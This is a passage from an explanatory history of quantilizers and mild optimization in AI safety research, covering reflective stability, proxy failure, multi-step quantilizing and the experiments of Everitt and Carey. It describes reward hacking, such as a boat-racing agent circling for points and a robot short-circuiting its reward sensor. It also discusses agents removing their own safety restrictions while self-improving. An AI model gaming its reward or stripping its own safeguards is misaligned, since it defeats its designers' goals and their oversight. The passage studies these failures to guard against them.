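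The cap on good surprises therefore applies to whole futures as well as to single actions. Designers who could tell good rare outcomes from bad ones could write the difference into U, but the quantilizer is meant for designers who can't. These designers lose nothing if they want a car painted, because painted cars are common. But the cap could make the quantilizer useless for preventing a disaster that would otherwise almost certainly happen.

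### Whether a quantilizer builds quantilizers

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI were more doubtful about the quantilizer's stability, writing in *Embedded Agency* that quantilization "doesn't seem likely to *tile*". In their view, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. Tiling is close to what Arbital calls reflective stability.

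This claim and Arbital's can both hold, though they seem to conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warehouse asks a 0.1-quantilizer to write a program that orders stock, and the base distribution γ is the distribution of programs that human programmers would write. The programs are listed below from highest to lowest score.

| Program | Probability under γ | Probability for a 0.1-quantilizer |
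|---|---|---|
| A maximizer | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| A quantilizer | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Carefully tuned ordering rules | 0.097 | 0.97 |
| Rough ordering rules | 0.900 | 0 |

The agent builds a maximizer only 1 percent of the time, although a maximizer scores highest. A satisficer would have no such limit if all four programs passed its threshold. But the agent also builds another quantilizer only 2 percent of the time, and it would do so even less often if a few programmers didn't like the design. It usually builds a set of fixed rules.

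Arbital's claim assumes that people seldom build powerful maximizers and that γ covers the agent's decisions about its successors. Demski and Garrabrant need the weaker assumption that neither U nor γ favours quantilizing for its own sake.

It is unclear what γ should contain when the agent considers changing its own code. People cannot edit how they make decisions, so a distribution based on ordinary human behaviour gives such edits zero probability, and the agent would never make them. This protects the method by ruling out self-improvement. To allow self-improvement, designers would have to base γ on engineers working on systems like the agent. If one engineer in 1,000 would remove the restriction to improve the system's score, a 0.01-quantilizer might remove it one time in ten.

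A successor needs the original base distribution as well as the algorithm. Suppose each new agent is a 0.1-quantilizer that uses its predecessor's behaviour as γ. The second agent picks from the top tenth of the top tenth, which is the top 1 percent of what people do. The fifth picks from the top 0.001 percent, and the bound on its hidden costs is 100,000 times the human average, although every agent correctly implements the quantilizer.

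Demski and Garrabrant mention that the existing proofs about trusting one's successors covered only limited decision rules, such as satisficing. A satisficer may approve of a maximizer, but researchers could at least prove something about when it may trust a later satisficer, and they had no comparable result for the quantilizer. The dispute matters most for an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself, and hardly at all for one that makes a single choice and never changes its own code.

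### Turning the dial

Demski and Garrabrant also thought that users would be tempted to keep lowering q, because doing so would seem to improve performance. Each reduction would also increase the risk, until the system failed, possibly suddenly.

Suppose a foundry has records of 10,000 shifts at a furnace, with output spread evenly between 50 and 100 tonnes. Running the furnace hotter produces more. In each of the ten most productive shifts, the heat cracked the lining, and the foundry lost 1,000 tonnes of production to the repair. U is the shift's output in tonnes, V is that output minus any production lost to repair, and γ gives every recorded way of running the furnace the same probability.

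| q | Average output in tonnes (U) | Chance of a cracked lining | Average after repairs (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.1% | 74 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 0.5% | 90 |
| 0.1 | 97.5 | 1% | 87.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.75 | 10% | −0.25 |
| 0.001 | 99.98 | 100% | −900 |

The best setting is 0.2. A manager who looks only at output has no reason to stop there, because output keeps rising all the way down the table. If she tries settings of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for one shift each, she has an 89 percent chance of seeing no cracks. She may well conclude that the system is safe and lower the setting again.

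The risk grows smoothly here, in proportion to 1/q, although she experiences it as sudden. She could avoid the trap by choosing q based on how much harm she is willing to accept, as in the trading example. But she would have to know the average hidden cost, which is 1 tonne per recorded shift, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone could estimate it. If she had records of only 500 shifts, there would be a 61 percent chance that none included a cracked lining. In that case she would estimate the hidden cost at zero and see no reason to be careful.

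### When every good score is costly

In June 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who had made the best-known case against satisficers, posted two diagrams that plot actions by their score and their hidden harm. In one, most actions score modestly and do little harm, a smaller group scores higher and also does little harm, and a much smaller group scores higher still but does enormous harm. Quantilizing can work in cases like this, which include the furnace, but it can go wrong if q is too large, which lets in too many mediocre actions, or too small, which leaves only the harmful ones.

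In Armstrong's other diagram, an action can score highly only by having a high hidden cost. Suppose that every tonne above 50 does two tonnes' worth of damage to the furnace, so that V = U − 2 × (U − 50) = 100 − U. Copying the recorded shifts gives an average V of 25, a 0.1-quantilizer gets 2.5 and a maximizer gets zero. Each step away from imitation lowers V because the score ranks the actions in exactly the wrong order. Armstrong rightly commented that the designers have then chosen a terrible proxy. A quantilizer relies on the score being a good guide among fairly ordinary actions, and limits the damage only when the score fails among more extreme ones.

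He also suggested a different rule, in which the agent chooses among all actions that score within some percentage of the maximum. This lets in fewer mediocre actions, but he accepted that it is more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the telephone helpline example, cutting callers off closes 900 calls a day and the next-best plan closes 70, so an agent restricted to scores within 10 percent of the top would always cut callers off. The rule ignores how rare an action is, whereas the quantilizer's protection depends on it.

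Armstrong's remedy was to set up the situation so that a safe plan scores close to the maximum. For example, an AI might get a utility of at most 1, for making one paperclip, and have steel, a furnace and mechanical arms nearby. If one safe plan nearly reaches the limit, many similar plans probably do too. The designers must judge correctly that such a plan exists, which is not hard for a paperclip.

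### Benefits that the score leaves out

Taylor's guarantee assumes that U may leave out harms but not benefits. Some shifts at the foundry may have low output because the crew stopped to maintain the furnace. U doesn't count the benefit of this maintenance, so a quantilizer drops those shifts and keeps the ones without maintenance.

Carey extended the guarantee to cover hidden benefits up to a limit, b. Suppose the designers know only that the hidden effects, good and bad together, average no worse than −k under γ. The actions below the cut-off have a total probability of 1 − q, so they can contribute at most (1 − q) × b to that average. The worst case is that they contribute all of it, which leaves room for more harm among the actions the quantilizer keeps:

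E[V] ≥ E[U] − (k + (1 − q) × b) / q

At the foundry, k is 1. If shifts have no hidden benefits, quantilizing at q = 0.2 guarantees 95 − 1/0.2 = 90 tonnes. If a shift can have hidden benefits worth 10 tonnes, that guarantee falls to 95 − (1 + 8)/0.2 = 50 tonnes, while copying the recorded shifts still guarantees 74. The best q is then about 0.66, which guarantees 77 tonnes, so quantilizing is hardly better than imitation.

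The quantilizer's guarantee disappears without a limit on hidden benefits. If hidden harms are also unlimited, imitating γ exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either plain maximizing or exact imitation. For example, if no shift could do more than 10 tonnes of hidden damage, the foundry could maximize and be sure of at least 90 tonnes.

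In his forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey asked which of these cases is realistic. He thought a fully general, autonomous system could do astronomical good or harm through effects nobody can trace, so imitation was the only option left for such a system. Imitation might produce a machine that thinks faster than people, but no better. For narrower tasks, he thought Taylor's assumption might hold if designers needed only a modest improvement on a human demonstrator and had captured everything important in the utility function or the demonstrations. The system would also have to avoid making huge unseen benefits rarer. Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far, but thought it was still an open question whether any realistic and important task met these conditions.

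### Where a safe distribution comes from

All of these calculations assume that somebody already has a base distribution, γ. It must make harmful actions very rare but useful ones common enough to find. For a 0.01-quantilizer to have an even chance of choosing a particular useful action, that action needs a probability of at least 0.5 percent under γ. Sampling directly from γ would then already succeed about once in 200 attempts.

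The simplest base distribution, which makes every action equally likely, does not produce a useful quantilizer. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee. Nearly all random strings of motor commands leave it twitching on the floor. If one string in 10³⁰ produced coffee, q would have to be about 10⁻³⁰, and the guarantee would limit expected harm only to 10³⁰ times the average, which is too weak to be useful.

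Imitating people is appealing because their actions are mostly useful and harmless. For example, people steering a robot with a joystick might make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer picks from the best quarter of their attempts, so it should succeed every time if the utility function U scores attempts that make coffee above those that don't. Its expected harm is at most four times theirs.

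A participant in another forum discussion pointed out that a very accurate model of a person might predict one action with near certainty. A quantilizer imitating that person would then have nothing to choose between, and any spread in the distribution would come from flaws in the model. The reply was that people often fail to take a good action only because they did not think of it, so engineers could vary the circumstances slightly, for example by listing the options in a different order or asking what the person would do if the room were a little colder. This adds variety, but it can distort the decision, since a colder room could change whether the person wears a jacket.

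Another suggestion was to give more weight to actions that would change the world less. This would require a sound measure of impact, which was already a problem for low-impact agents.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn argued that safety and usefulness can't be separated this way. A system that copies a good person once is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because good people rarely do either. Designers can instead base the distribution γ on unusually capable people, but such people also do more damage when they are wrong. A brilliant biologist might invent something valuable that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. He also could not see how Taylor's targeted-impact version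 avoided this problem, since it seemed to him to lead to the same algorithm.

His conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The furnace at q = 0.2 produces 20 tonnes more than imitation and is better by the designers' own standard, despite the higher chance of a crack. A commenter also objected that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the distribution it draws from. On this view, the method suits tasks where people's ordinary behaviour is safe and only light selection is needed. The same commenter worried more about base distributions that were never safe, a problem that became more pressing when engineers started to build them from learned models of text.

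### Seven bits

In 2021 a LessWrong contributor argued that quantilizers were an old idea in another form. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction p of all strategies performs roughly like a perfect maximizer that can write at most log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 6.6 bits at 1 percent and about 20 at one in a million. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and were not satisfied with the idea, so the contributor regarded quantilizers as a failure.

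There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies that can be written in n bits or fewer, so if the base distribution favours short strategies, the best of these has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c. A quantilizer that keeps only the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the distribution must therefore do at least as well as that strategy.

The other half uses a program that lists strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so such a strategy is almost certain to appear within the first few times 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer can identify it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits plus a fixed number to specify the program.

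The mathematics seems sound, but what the bits can achieve depends on the list they select from. If the list contains 100 plans that people wrote, seven bits are enough to identify any one of them, and even a perfect maximizer can only pick the best of the 100. If the list contains random motor commands, the same seven bits select the least useless movement. If it contains short computer programs, they might select something dangerous. The earlier worry about restricting an AI's output is that a clever system might do a great deal with a few well-chosen words. A quantilizer can't choose its words freely, because it can only select something that γ already contains.

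The limited maximizer keeps the quantilizer's protection if someone draws a new random list for each decision. The chance that a given plan appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its probability under γ, and the maximizer can choose only plans on the list. So the form of the equivalence that holds best is a reason to trust such a maximizer as much as a 0.01-quantilizer.

A further difficulty is that the two kinds of agent match only up to a constant number of extra bits, and each extra bit doubles the bound on hidden costs. Ten extra bits hardly affect a comparison between strategies thousands of bits long, but they multiply the bound by 1,024. At q = 0.01, that raises it from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 100,000.

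Bits are a useful measure of optimization strength, and by that measure the quantilizer does poorly. Jermyn similarly argues that quantilizing adds few bits of optimization and takes a lot of computation. Suppose the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve. The top 1 percent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one in a million average about 4.9. Going from the first group to the second takes 10,000 times as many draws and makes the bound on harm 10,000 times as large, but the improvement over the mean is less than twice as large. Designers who need a plan far beyond anything people would think of won't get it this way at an acceptable q.

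### Four ways for a measure to fail

Most of these objections concern how far a proxy can be trusted once somebody optimizes it, which is the subject of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to confuse, all of which could affect a coach who picks basketball players by height.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | The coach's version |
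|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks errors in the measure | The tallest candidates play less well than their height suggests |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship breaks down | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Somebody raises the measure in a way that does not raise the goal | The coach gives the team high-heeled shoes |
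| Adversarial | Other people with their own aims exploit the measure | Players exaggerate their height |

Quantilizing mainly addresses extremal Goodhart failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two cases. In the first, people simplify a relationship that only looks simple within the range they have observed, such as a slight curve that looks like a straight line. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

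Garrabrant had earlier given a geometric example in which U and V are correlated, but every option lies inside the circle U² + V² = 100. Most options lie near the centre, and picking the best of a few by U tends to raise V as well. An option with a U of 6 can have a V of up to 8, while one with a U of 9.9 can have a V of at most 1.4. A maximizer that searches long enough therefore ends up with a U of nearly 10 and a V of about zero. A quantilizer with a moderate q picks from the options where the correlation still holds.

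Demski and Garrabrant explain why a better estimate of V might not solve this. An ideal reasoner could allow for the chance that extreme options are bad, but the agent's search would find proposals that look good even to that reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone's judgement, including a human's, would be reliable on them. Quantilizing makes such proposals unlikely, which avoids the need to judge them.

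Quantilizing is the wrong tool for regressional failure. If U is V plus random noise, and V and the noise vary equally around zero, a plan that scores 10 is worth 5 on average and one that scores 8 is worth 4. The top plan is still the best choice, so an agent that picks at random from the top 10 percent loses value. The remedy is to correct each score for the noise, which can change the ranking. Suppose V usually lies within a few points of zero, and a faulty instrument always adds or subtracts 10. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means V is 1, and a reading of −8 means V is 2, so the plan with the lower reading is better.

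It is harder to say whether the 1/q bound covers the causal and adversarial kinds. The bound applies no matter why U overrates an action, so it covers a team in high heels if the coach's records include such teams and the designers know the average error. But it treats that average as fixed, and the agent's own choices sometimes change it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses wind-speed data to choose sites for windmills, which slow the wind. Data collected before any windmills were built understates the error in a valley full of them.

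Other people can change the average too. In the discussion below *When to use quantilization*, the example was a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils' test results pass some mark. This works if the applicants' results contain only a limited amount of "counterfeit performance". One reply pointed out that nobody had shown the amount stays limited once teachers respond to the rule, since all of them might exploit the measure as far as they can. If one teacher in 100 drills pupils for the test, at most one in ten of those hired by a 0.1-quantilizer will be such a teacher. If half of all teachers start drilling after hearing how the school chooses, the bound rises above 1, and the top tenth may consist entirely of teachers who drill.

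## Quantilizers over many steps, and the first experiments, 2016 to 2019

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, but most useful systems make many choices in a row. MIRI warned in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The trouble comes from the cap on how much more likely the agent can make an action than people do. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each of n steps gets the benefit of the cap's slack n times, so for a whole sequence of actions the limit is:

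Q(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≤ γ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) / qⁿ

At q = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 10 for a single choice and 10 billion (10¹⁰) for a sequence of ten choices. Whether this matters depends on how the hidden harm arises.

### Ten days of painkillers

Suppose a hospital lets software set a patient's daily dose of a painkiller for ten days. Doctors give a high dose on one day in ten, at random, and a standard dose otherwise. The score U measures only pain relief, so the high dose always ranks first. The high dose makes up exactly the top 10 percent of γ, so a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning gives it every day.

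If the only hidden harm is that each high dose causes a day of nausea, the guarantee still holds. Over the ten days, doctors cause one day of nausea on average and the software causes ten, which is 1/q times as many. The harm on each day depends only on that day's dose, so the limit holds for each day separately and therefore for the total.

Suppose ten high doses in a row destroy the patient's liver. Doctors following their usual habits would give ten in a row with probability 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. The software is certain to do so, although it never exceeds its cap on any single day.

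The designers could have the software quantilize once over complete ten-day courses of treatment, ranked by total pain relief. Or they could keep the daily choice and use a much weaker setting. To limit the ten choices together to a factor of 10, each would need q = 0.1^(1/10), about 0.79.

| Who sets the dose | Average high-dose days | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
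| 0.79-quantilizer, choosing each day | 1.26 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1-quantilizer, choosing one ten-day course | 2.85 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1-quantilizer, choosing each day | 10 | Certain |

Choosing whole courses gives more pain relief than choosing weakly each day, for the same protection. But the benefit shrinks as the course gets longer. Over 100 days, a 0.1-quantilizer that picks a complete course gives about 15 or 16 high doses, against the doctors' 10. It can make any course at most ten times as likely as the doctors would, and in a longer course that single factor of ten is spread over more days.

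Giving the agent only short-term goals makes it safer but does not remove the problem. An agent that cares only about how the patient feels this evening will not use a series of harmless-looking steps to reach some distant goal. But the daily quantilizer above is already that short-sighted, and it still destroys the liver because the high dose scores better on each day considered separately.

The same question applies to MIRI's example of a trading system. A reader commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that if a system quantilizes each day on the stock market separately, correlations between the days can compound, making the result worse than the single-choice guarantee suggests.

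Even when harms simply add up, the guarantee can fail if earlier choices change the situation in which later ones are made. Suppose a fishing fleet quantilizes its catch each year. By the fifth year it may have left so few fish that an ordinary catch would finish off the stock. The cap for that year is based on the harm ordinary fishermen would do in the same depleted sea, not the harm they would have done if they had been in charge from the start.

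### Penalties attached to states

Taylor had considered a series of independent games in which both scores and costs add up. Vanessa Kosoy developed a more general treatment that allows each choice to affect the next one, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. Kosoy began this work in an essay on the Alignment Forum and completed it in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018).

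Such a process has a finite list of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a finite list of actions. For each state and action, fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. Each state carries a reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and tries to collect a high average reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

In Kosoy's version, each state also has a nonnegative penalty that the agent cannot see. The designers know only that a trusted reference policy, such as the way people do the job, incurs an average penalty of at most 1. A number η sets how heavily penalties count against rewards. One natural choice for η is the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true value when people do the job.

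As in Taylor's game against an adversary, the agent picks the policy that does best if the penalties turn out as badly as possible. The adversary's best move is to put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately compared with the reference policy. The guaranteed value of a policy π is therefore:

average reward under π − η × (the largest ratio, over all states, of π's share of time there to the reference policy's share)

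A delivery robot illustrates this. Human drivers spend 60 percent of their time on main roads, 38 percent on side streets and 2 percent cutting through a park. The rewards for these routes are 5, 4 and 12, and η is 0.2.

| Policy | Main roads | Side streets | Park | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers | 60% | 38% | 2% | 4.76 | 1 | 4.56 |
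| Use the park twice as much | 96% | 0% | 4% | 5.28 | 2 | 4.88 |
| Use the park ten times as much | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.40 | 10 | 4.40 |

The best of these three is for the robot to use the park a little more than people do. If human drivers never entered the park, the ratio would be infinite for any robot that did, so the robot would have to stay out.

If the robot could divide its time freely among the states, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of the drivers' time. Usually it cannot, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. Kosoy's policy, which the essays call "quantilal", therefore has no simple description as a top fraction and must be calculated.

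The calculation is manageable because the agent doesn't need to remember its whole history. A policy that looks only at the time and the current state can do as well as any other. If the discount is geometric, meaning that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before, the policy can ignore the time too, and Kosoy calls such a policy stationary. Both results also hold for an ordinary maximizer. But a maximizer can always follow a policy that makes one definite choice in each state, whereas the quantilal policy sometimes has to choose at random, just as the original quantilizer relies on random choice for its protection.

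Kosoy first showed how to find a policy as close to the best as desired in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The follow-up of April 2018 gave an exact method:

1. For every state and action, introduce an unknown for the share of time the agent spends in that state taking that action. Add one more unknown for the guaranteed value.
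2. Require the shares to be non-negative, to add up to 1, and to be consistent with the way each state leads to the next. Set them to zero in any state the reference policy never visits.
3. For each remaining state, require the guaranteed value to be no higher than what the agent would get if the adversary put the whole penalty there.
4. Find the highest guaranteed value that meets these conditions. The shares then give the policy, because the probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent there.

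All the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, the kind of problem Soares used to explain why maxima occur at extremes. The solution still lies at the limits of the constraints, but these now include the worst-case penalties, so the resulting policy is conservative.

A town with 1,000 locations and five possible moves gives 5,001 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can handle. The result therefore answers the possible objection that quantilizing over many steps is hopelessly harder than maximizing. It does not make quantilizing practical in a large world, where even exact maximizing is infeasible.

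The guarantee also requires that the penalty depend only on the current state. In the hospital, if the state records only today's dose, no penalty on states can represent damage from ten high doses in a row. If the state also records how many high doses the patient has had in a row, then "ten in a row" is a state that doctors almost never reach, and the ratio protects the patient. The designers need to know that successive doses are worth recording, but not that this state is dangerous.

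They could avoid this by recording the entire history, but with two possible doses the number of states would then double every day. Ten days give 1,024 histories, and thirty days give more than a billion. Even an algorithm that is fast in the number of states would soon become impractical.

Kosoy also assumed that the agent knows in advance how its actions change the world, and listed learning in an unfamiliar environment as a next step. Kosoy hoped that quantilizing could then protect an agent from traps, which are mistakes it cannot recover from, as long as the reference policy seldom falls into them. A learner that explores by trial and error has no such protection.

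### Observed reward and true reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues at the Australian National University and DeepMind had already studied agents that do have to learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. They distinguished the observed reward (U), which the agent receives, from the true reward (V), which the designers care about. In a corrupt state, the two differ.

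One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another, hypothetical example is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

They first proved that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well. Every world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. It loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

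So they added the assumptions that at most m states are corrupt and that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. They also assumed that good states are common, with at least half of the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

Even under these generous assumptions, a maximizer can fail almost completely, because the highest observed reward may be in a corrupt state. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly. If it has no way to tell which states are corrupt, it chooses the observed reward that it considers the best evidence of a good state, and that reward may come from a corrupt state.

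Everitt and colleagues proposed an agent that wanders at random until it has visited every state, lists all those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. If there are N states, at least (1 − δ) × N of them are on the list. At most m of those are corrupt, with a true reward of zero in the worst case, and the rest are worth at least δ. So:

average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − m / ((1 − δ) × N))

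The right side is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives (1 − √(m/N))². For example, if one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states meet it, no more than one of those is corrupt, and the agent gets a true reward of at least 0.94. Its regret, meaning its shortfall from an agent that knows everything about its world, is then at most 0.06, while the maximizer's can be close to 1.

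Unlike Taylor's agent, this one has no human behaviour to draw on and gives every state above the threshold the same chance of being chosen. That makes it something like a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable options. Random choice protects it only because good states are assumed to outnumber false ones. That assumption doesn't hold for a robot choosing at random among motor commands, like the one that was supposed to make coffee.

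Random choice also helps only if the corrupt states tend to be ones the agent would otherwise choose. Everitt and colleagues admit that randomizing would achieve nothing if corrupt states were distributed at random. They argue that in cases like the boat race the agent prefers exactly the corrupt states, and they compare their method to shuffling a list before sorting it with an algorithm that is slow on certain orders.

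Ordinary ways of adding randomness to a learner do not give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that occasionally tries a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one. For the same reason, Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling from high-scoring policies when an agent cannot stay in one place, since a thousand policies may all lead to the same false reward. Their general version favours policies that draw reward from many different states. They describe it as impractical because of the data, memory and computation it would need.

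They regarded quantilizing as the fallback for an agent that learns about each state only by being in it. If the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering really deserves such a high reward, it could check its own reading against the answer, and under suitable assumptions it could learn the true rewards exactly.

### A grid with one false tile

To illustrate the theory, Everitt and colleagues built a small grid on which an agent could move in four directions or stay put. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, where the observed and true rewards were both 0.9, and every empty tile gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time.

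They compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action and mostly takes the best, and with a "softmax" version that chooses more randomly. The average true rewards were:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
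| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 in every version but earned almost no true reward, because it stayed on the false tile. The quantilizing agent observed about the same reward and earned far more, though its earnings varied widely between runs. This variation comes from the agent's design, since it picks one tile and stays there, and a run that lands on the false tile earns almost nothing.

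For all three thresholds, only the goal tiles and the false tile qualify, so an agent that picks among them at random should average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, the true reward falls from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rises, although it should stay about the same because the same two tiles qualify each time. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance over 100 runs. Everitt and colleagues remark only that the best threshold varied with the number of goal tiles. The worst of the three results came from δ = 0.8, the value their formula recommends for a grid of 25 tiles with one false tile.

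The formula's assumption also fails on this grid. It would require at least half the tiles to be worth 0.5 or more, but almost all are worth 0.1. The experiment therefore shows a quantilizing agent doing better than a maximizer outside the theorem's conditions, so it is a weak test of the theorem.

### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

In a February 2019 forum post, Carey said that finding out whether quantilization suited any realistic task now mainly required experiments. Besides the conditions on hidden harms and benefits, he required better attempts to score far enough above average to justify the added risk. If human behaviour causes an average hidden harm of k, going from plain imitation to a 0.5-quantilizer raises the worst-case average harm from k to 2k. The better half of human attempts must then score, on average, more than k above the overall average, or the designers would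 do better to copy people exactly.

His paper of the same year tested quantilizers on harder problems than the grid, using demonstrations by human players. In three games from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning agents, he gave the agent a proxy in place of the real objective.

| Game | Proxy the agent saw (U) | What counted (V) | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
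| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The game's own score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

For Mountain Car, the experimenter played 901 games by hand. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 attempts at Hopper in about four hours. The paper lists 1,462 of these as Carey's and 2,273 as the volunteer's, which is 100 short of the total. The 380 pinball games came from an existing collection of Atari games played by people.

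Carey's quantilizers ranked whole games, so they avoided the cap that multiplies with each step and ruins step-by-step quantilizing. To build one, he sorted the recordings by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate the players in those games. Training on all the recordings gave a plain imitator. The maximizers were three kinds of reinforcement learner, the strongest of which trained on 50 million frames of pinball. The paper's description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each with five training runs.

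In all three games, the maximizer got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers beat it on the true score. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q brought no real improvement over the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This was nearly the opposite of what the theory suggested. Pinball was the only game in which the guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. In the other two games, the proxy left out both benefits and harms, with no limit on either.

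The success in Hopper does make sense on other grounds. Human attempts that leaned further forward also tended to go better, so the proxy was a sensible guide to ordinary play and failed only when the maximizer pushed it to an extreme. People proposed quantilizers for this situation.

The pinball experiment may have had too little data, since the top 1 percent of 380 games is only about four games. The proxy score also showed no clear trend as q fell, whereas it rose in the other two games. If selecting the best-scoring games does not produce an agent that scores better, the selection has not carried over into behaviour, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether selection is safe. Carey named two other sources of error: the agents had only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximated a quantilizer.

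The Hopper agent also departed from the design by taking the average of the movements its network predicted at each moment, instead of choosing one at random. If half the players would bend a knee and half would straighten it, the average is to keep the knee still, which none of them would do. Taylor's guarantee does not cover an agent that takes actions absent from the demonstrations. This agent was the clearest success for quantilizing in these experiments, although the guarantee did not strictly apply to it and did not hold in this game anyway.

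He concluded that, in practice, quantilization might help in many more cases than the guarantee covers. He also noted that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch had independently arrived at much the same method in 2017, for planning with a learned model of the world. In their version, the unreliable score is the model's forecast of how well a plan will turn out.

### Tests with the flaw known in advance

The early experiments of 2017 and 2019 confirmed that reinforcement learners exploit a faulty reward, as the boat race had already shown, and that agents restrained in roughly Taylor's way exploit it less. Everitt and colleagues placed the false tile themselves. Carey chose Video Pinball because people already knew about the bumper trick, and wrote a function to detect it. In both cases the researchers could measure V exactly, which made the comparison possible.

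But the case for mild optimization concerns the risk that an agent that plans far better than its designers will choose an option they never imagined. None of these agents was a strong planner, and the worst they could do was sit on a tile, fall over or play dull pinball. The tests also could not show whether a quantilizer keeps a rare disaster rare. If one human game in 10,000 contained a disastrous move, there would be a 96 percent chance that Carey's 380 pinball games included none.

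It is unclear whether anyone has repeated either experiment. Later tests of related methods mostly used language models, which already provide a distribution of human-like behaviour. Long afterwards, in a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, one participant called the quantilizer "a cool idea" but said that how to train one was still an open problem. Carey's method partly solves this for simple games, but it discards nearly all the recordings when q is small.

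## Proofs about optimizing a flawed proxy, 2020 to 2026

Arbital's claim about extremes rested on thought experiments and an analogy with linear programming. Since 2020, several groups have built mathematical models of an agent that optimizes a flawed proxy and proved results about them. The proofs make the assumptions explicit, but they cannot show that real systems resemble the models.

### Leaving out something people value

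In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the world as a list of attributes that a designer cares about. She prefers more of every attribute, but they all draw on the same limited resources. She gives a robot a proxy, U, that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until U is as high as possible.

They first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from U ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that U includes. That would raise U, so the state would not be final.

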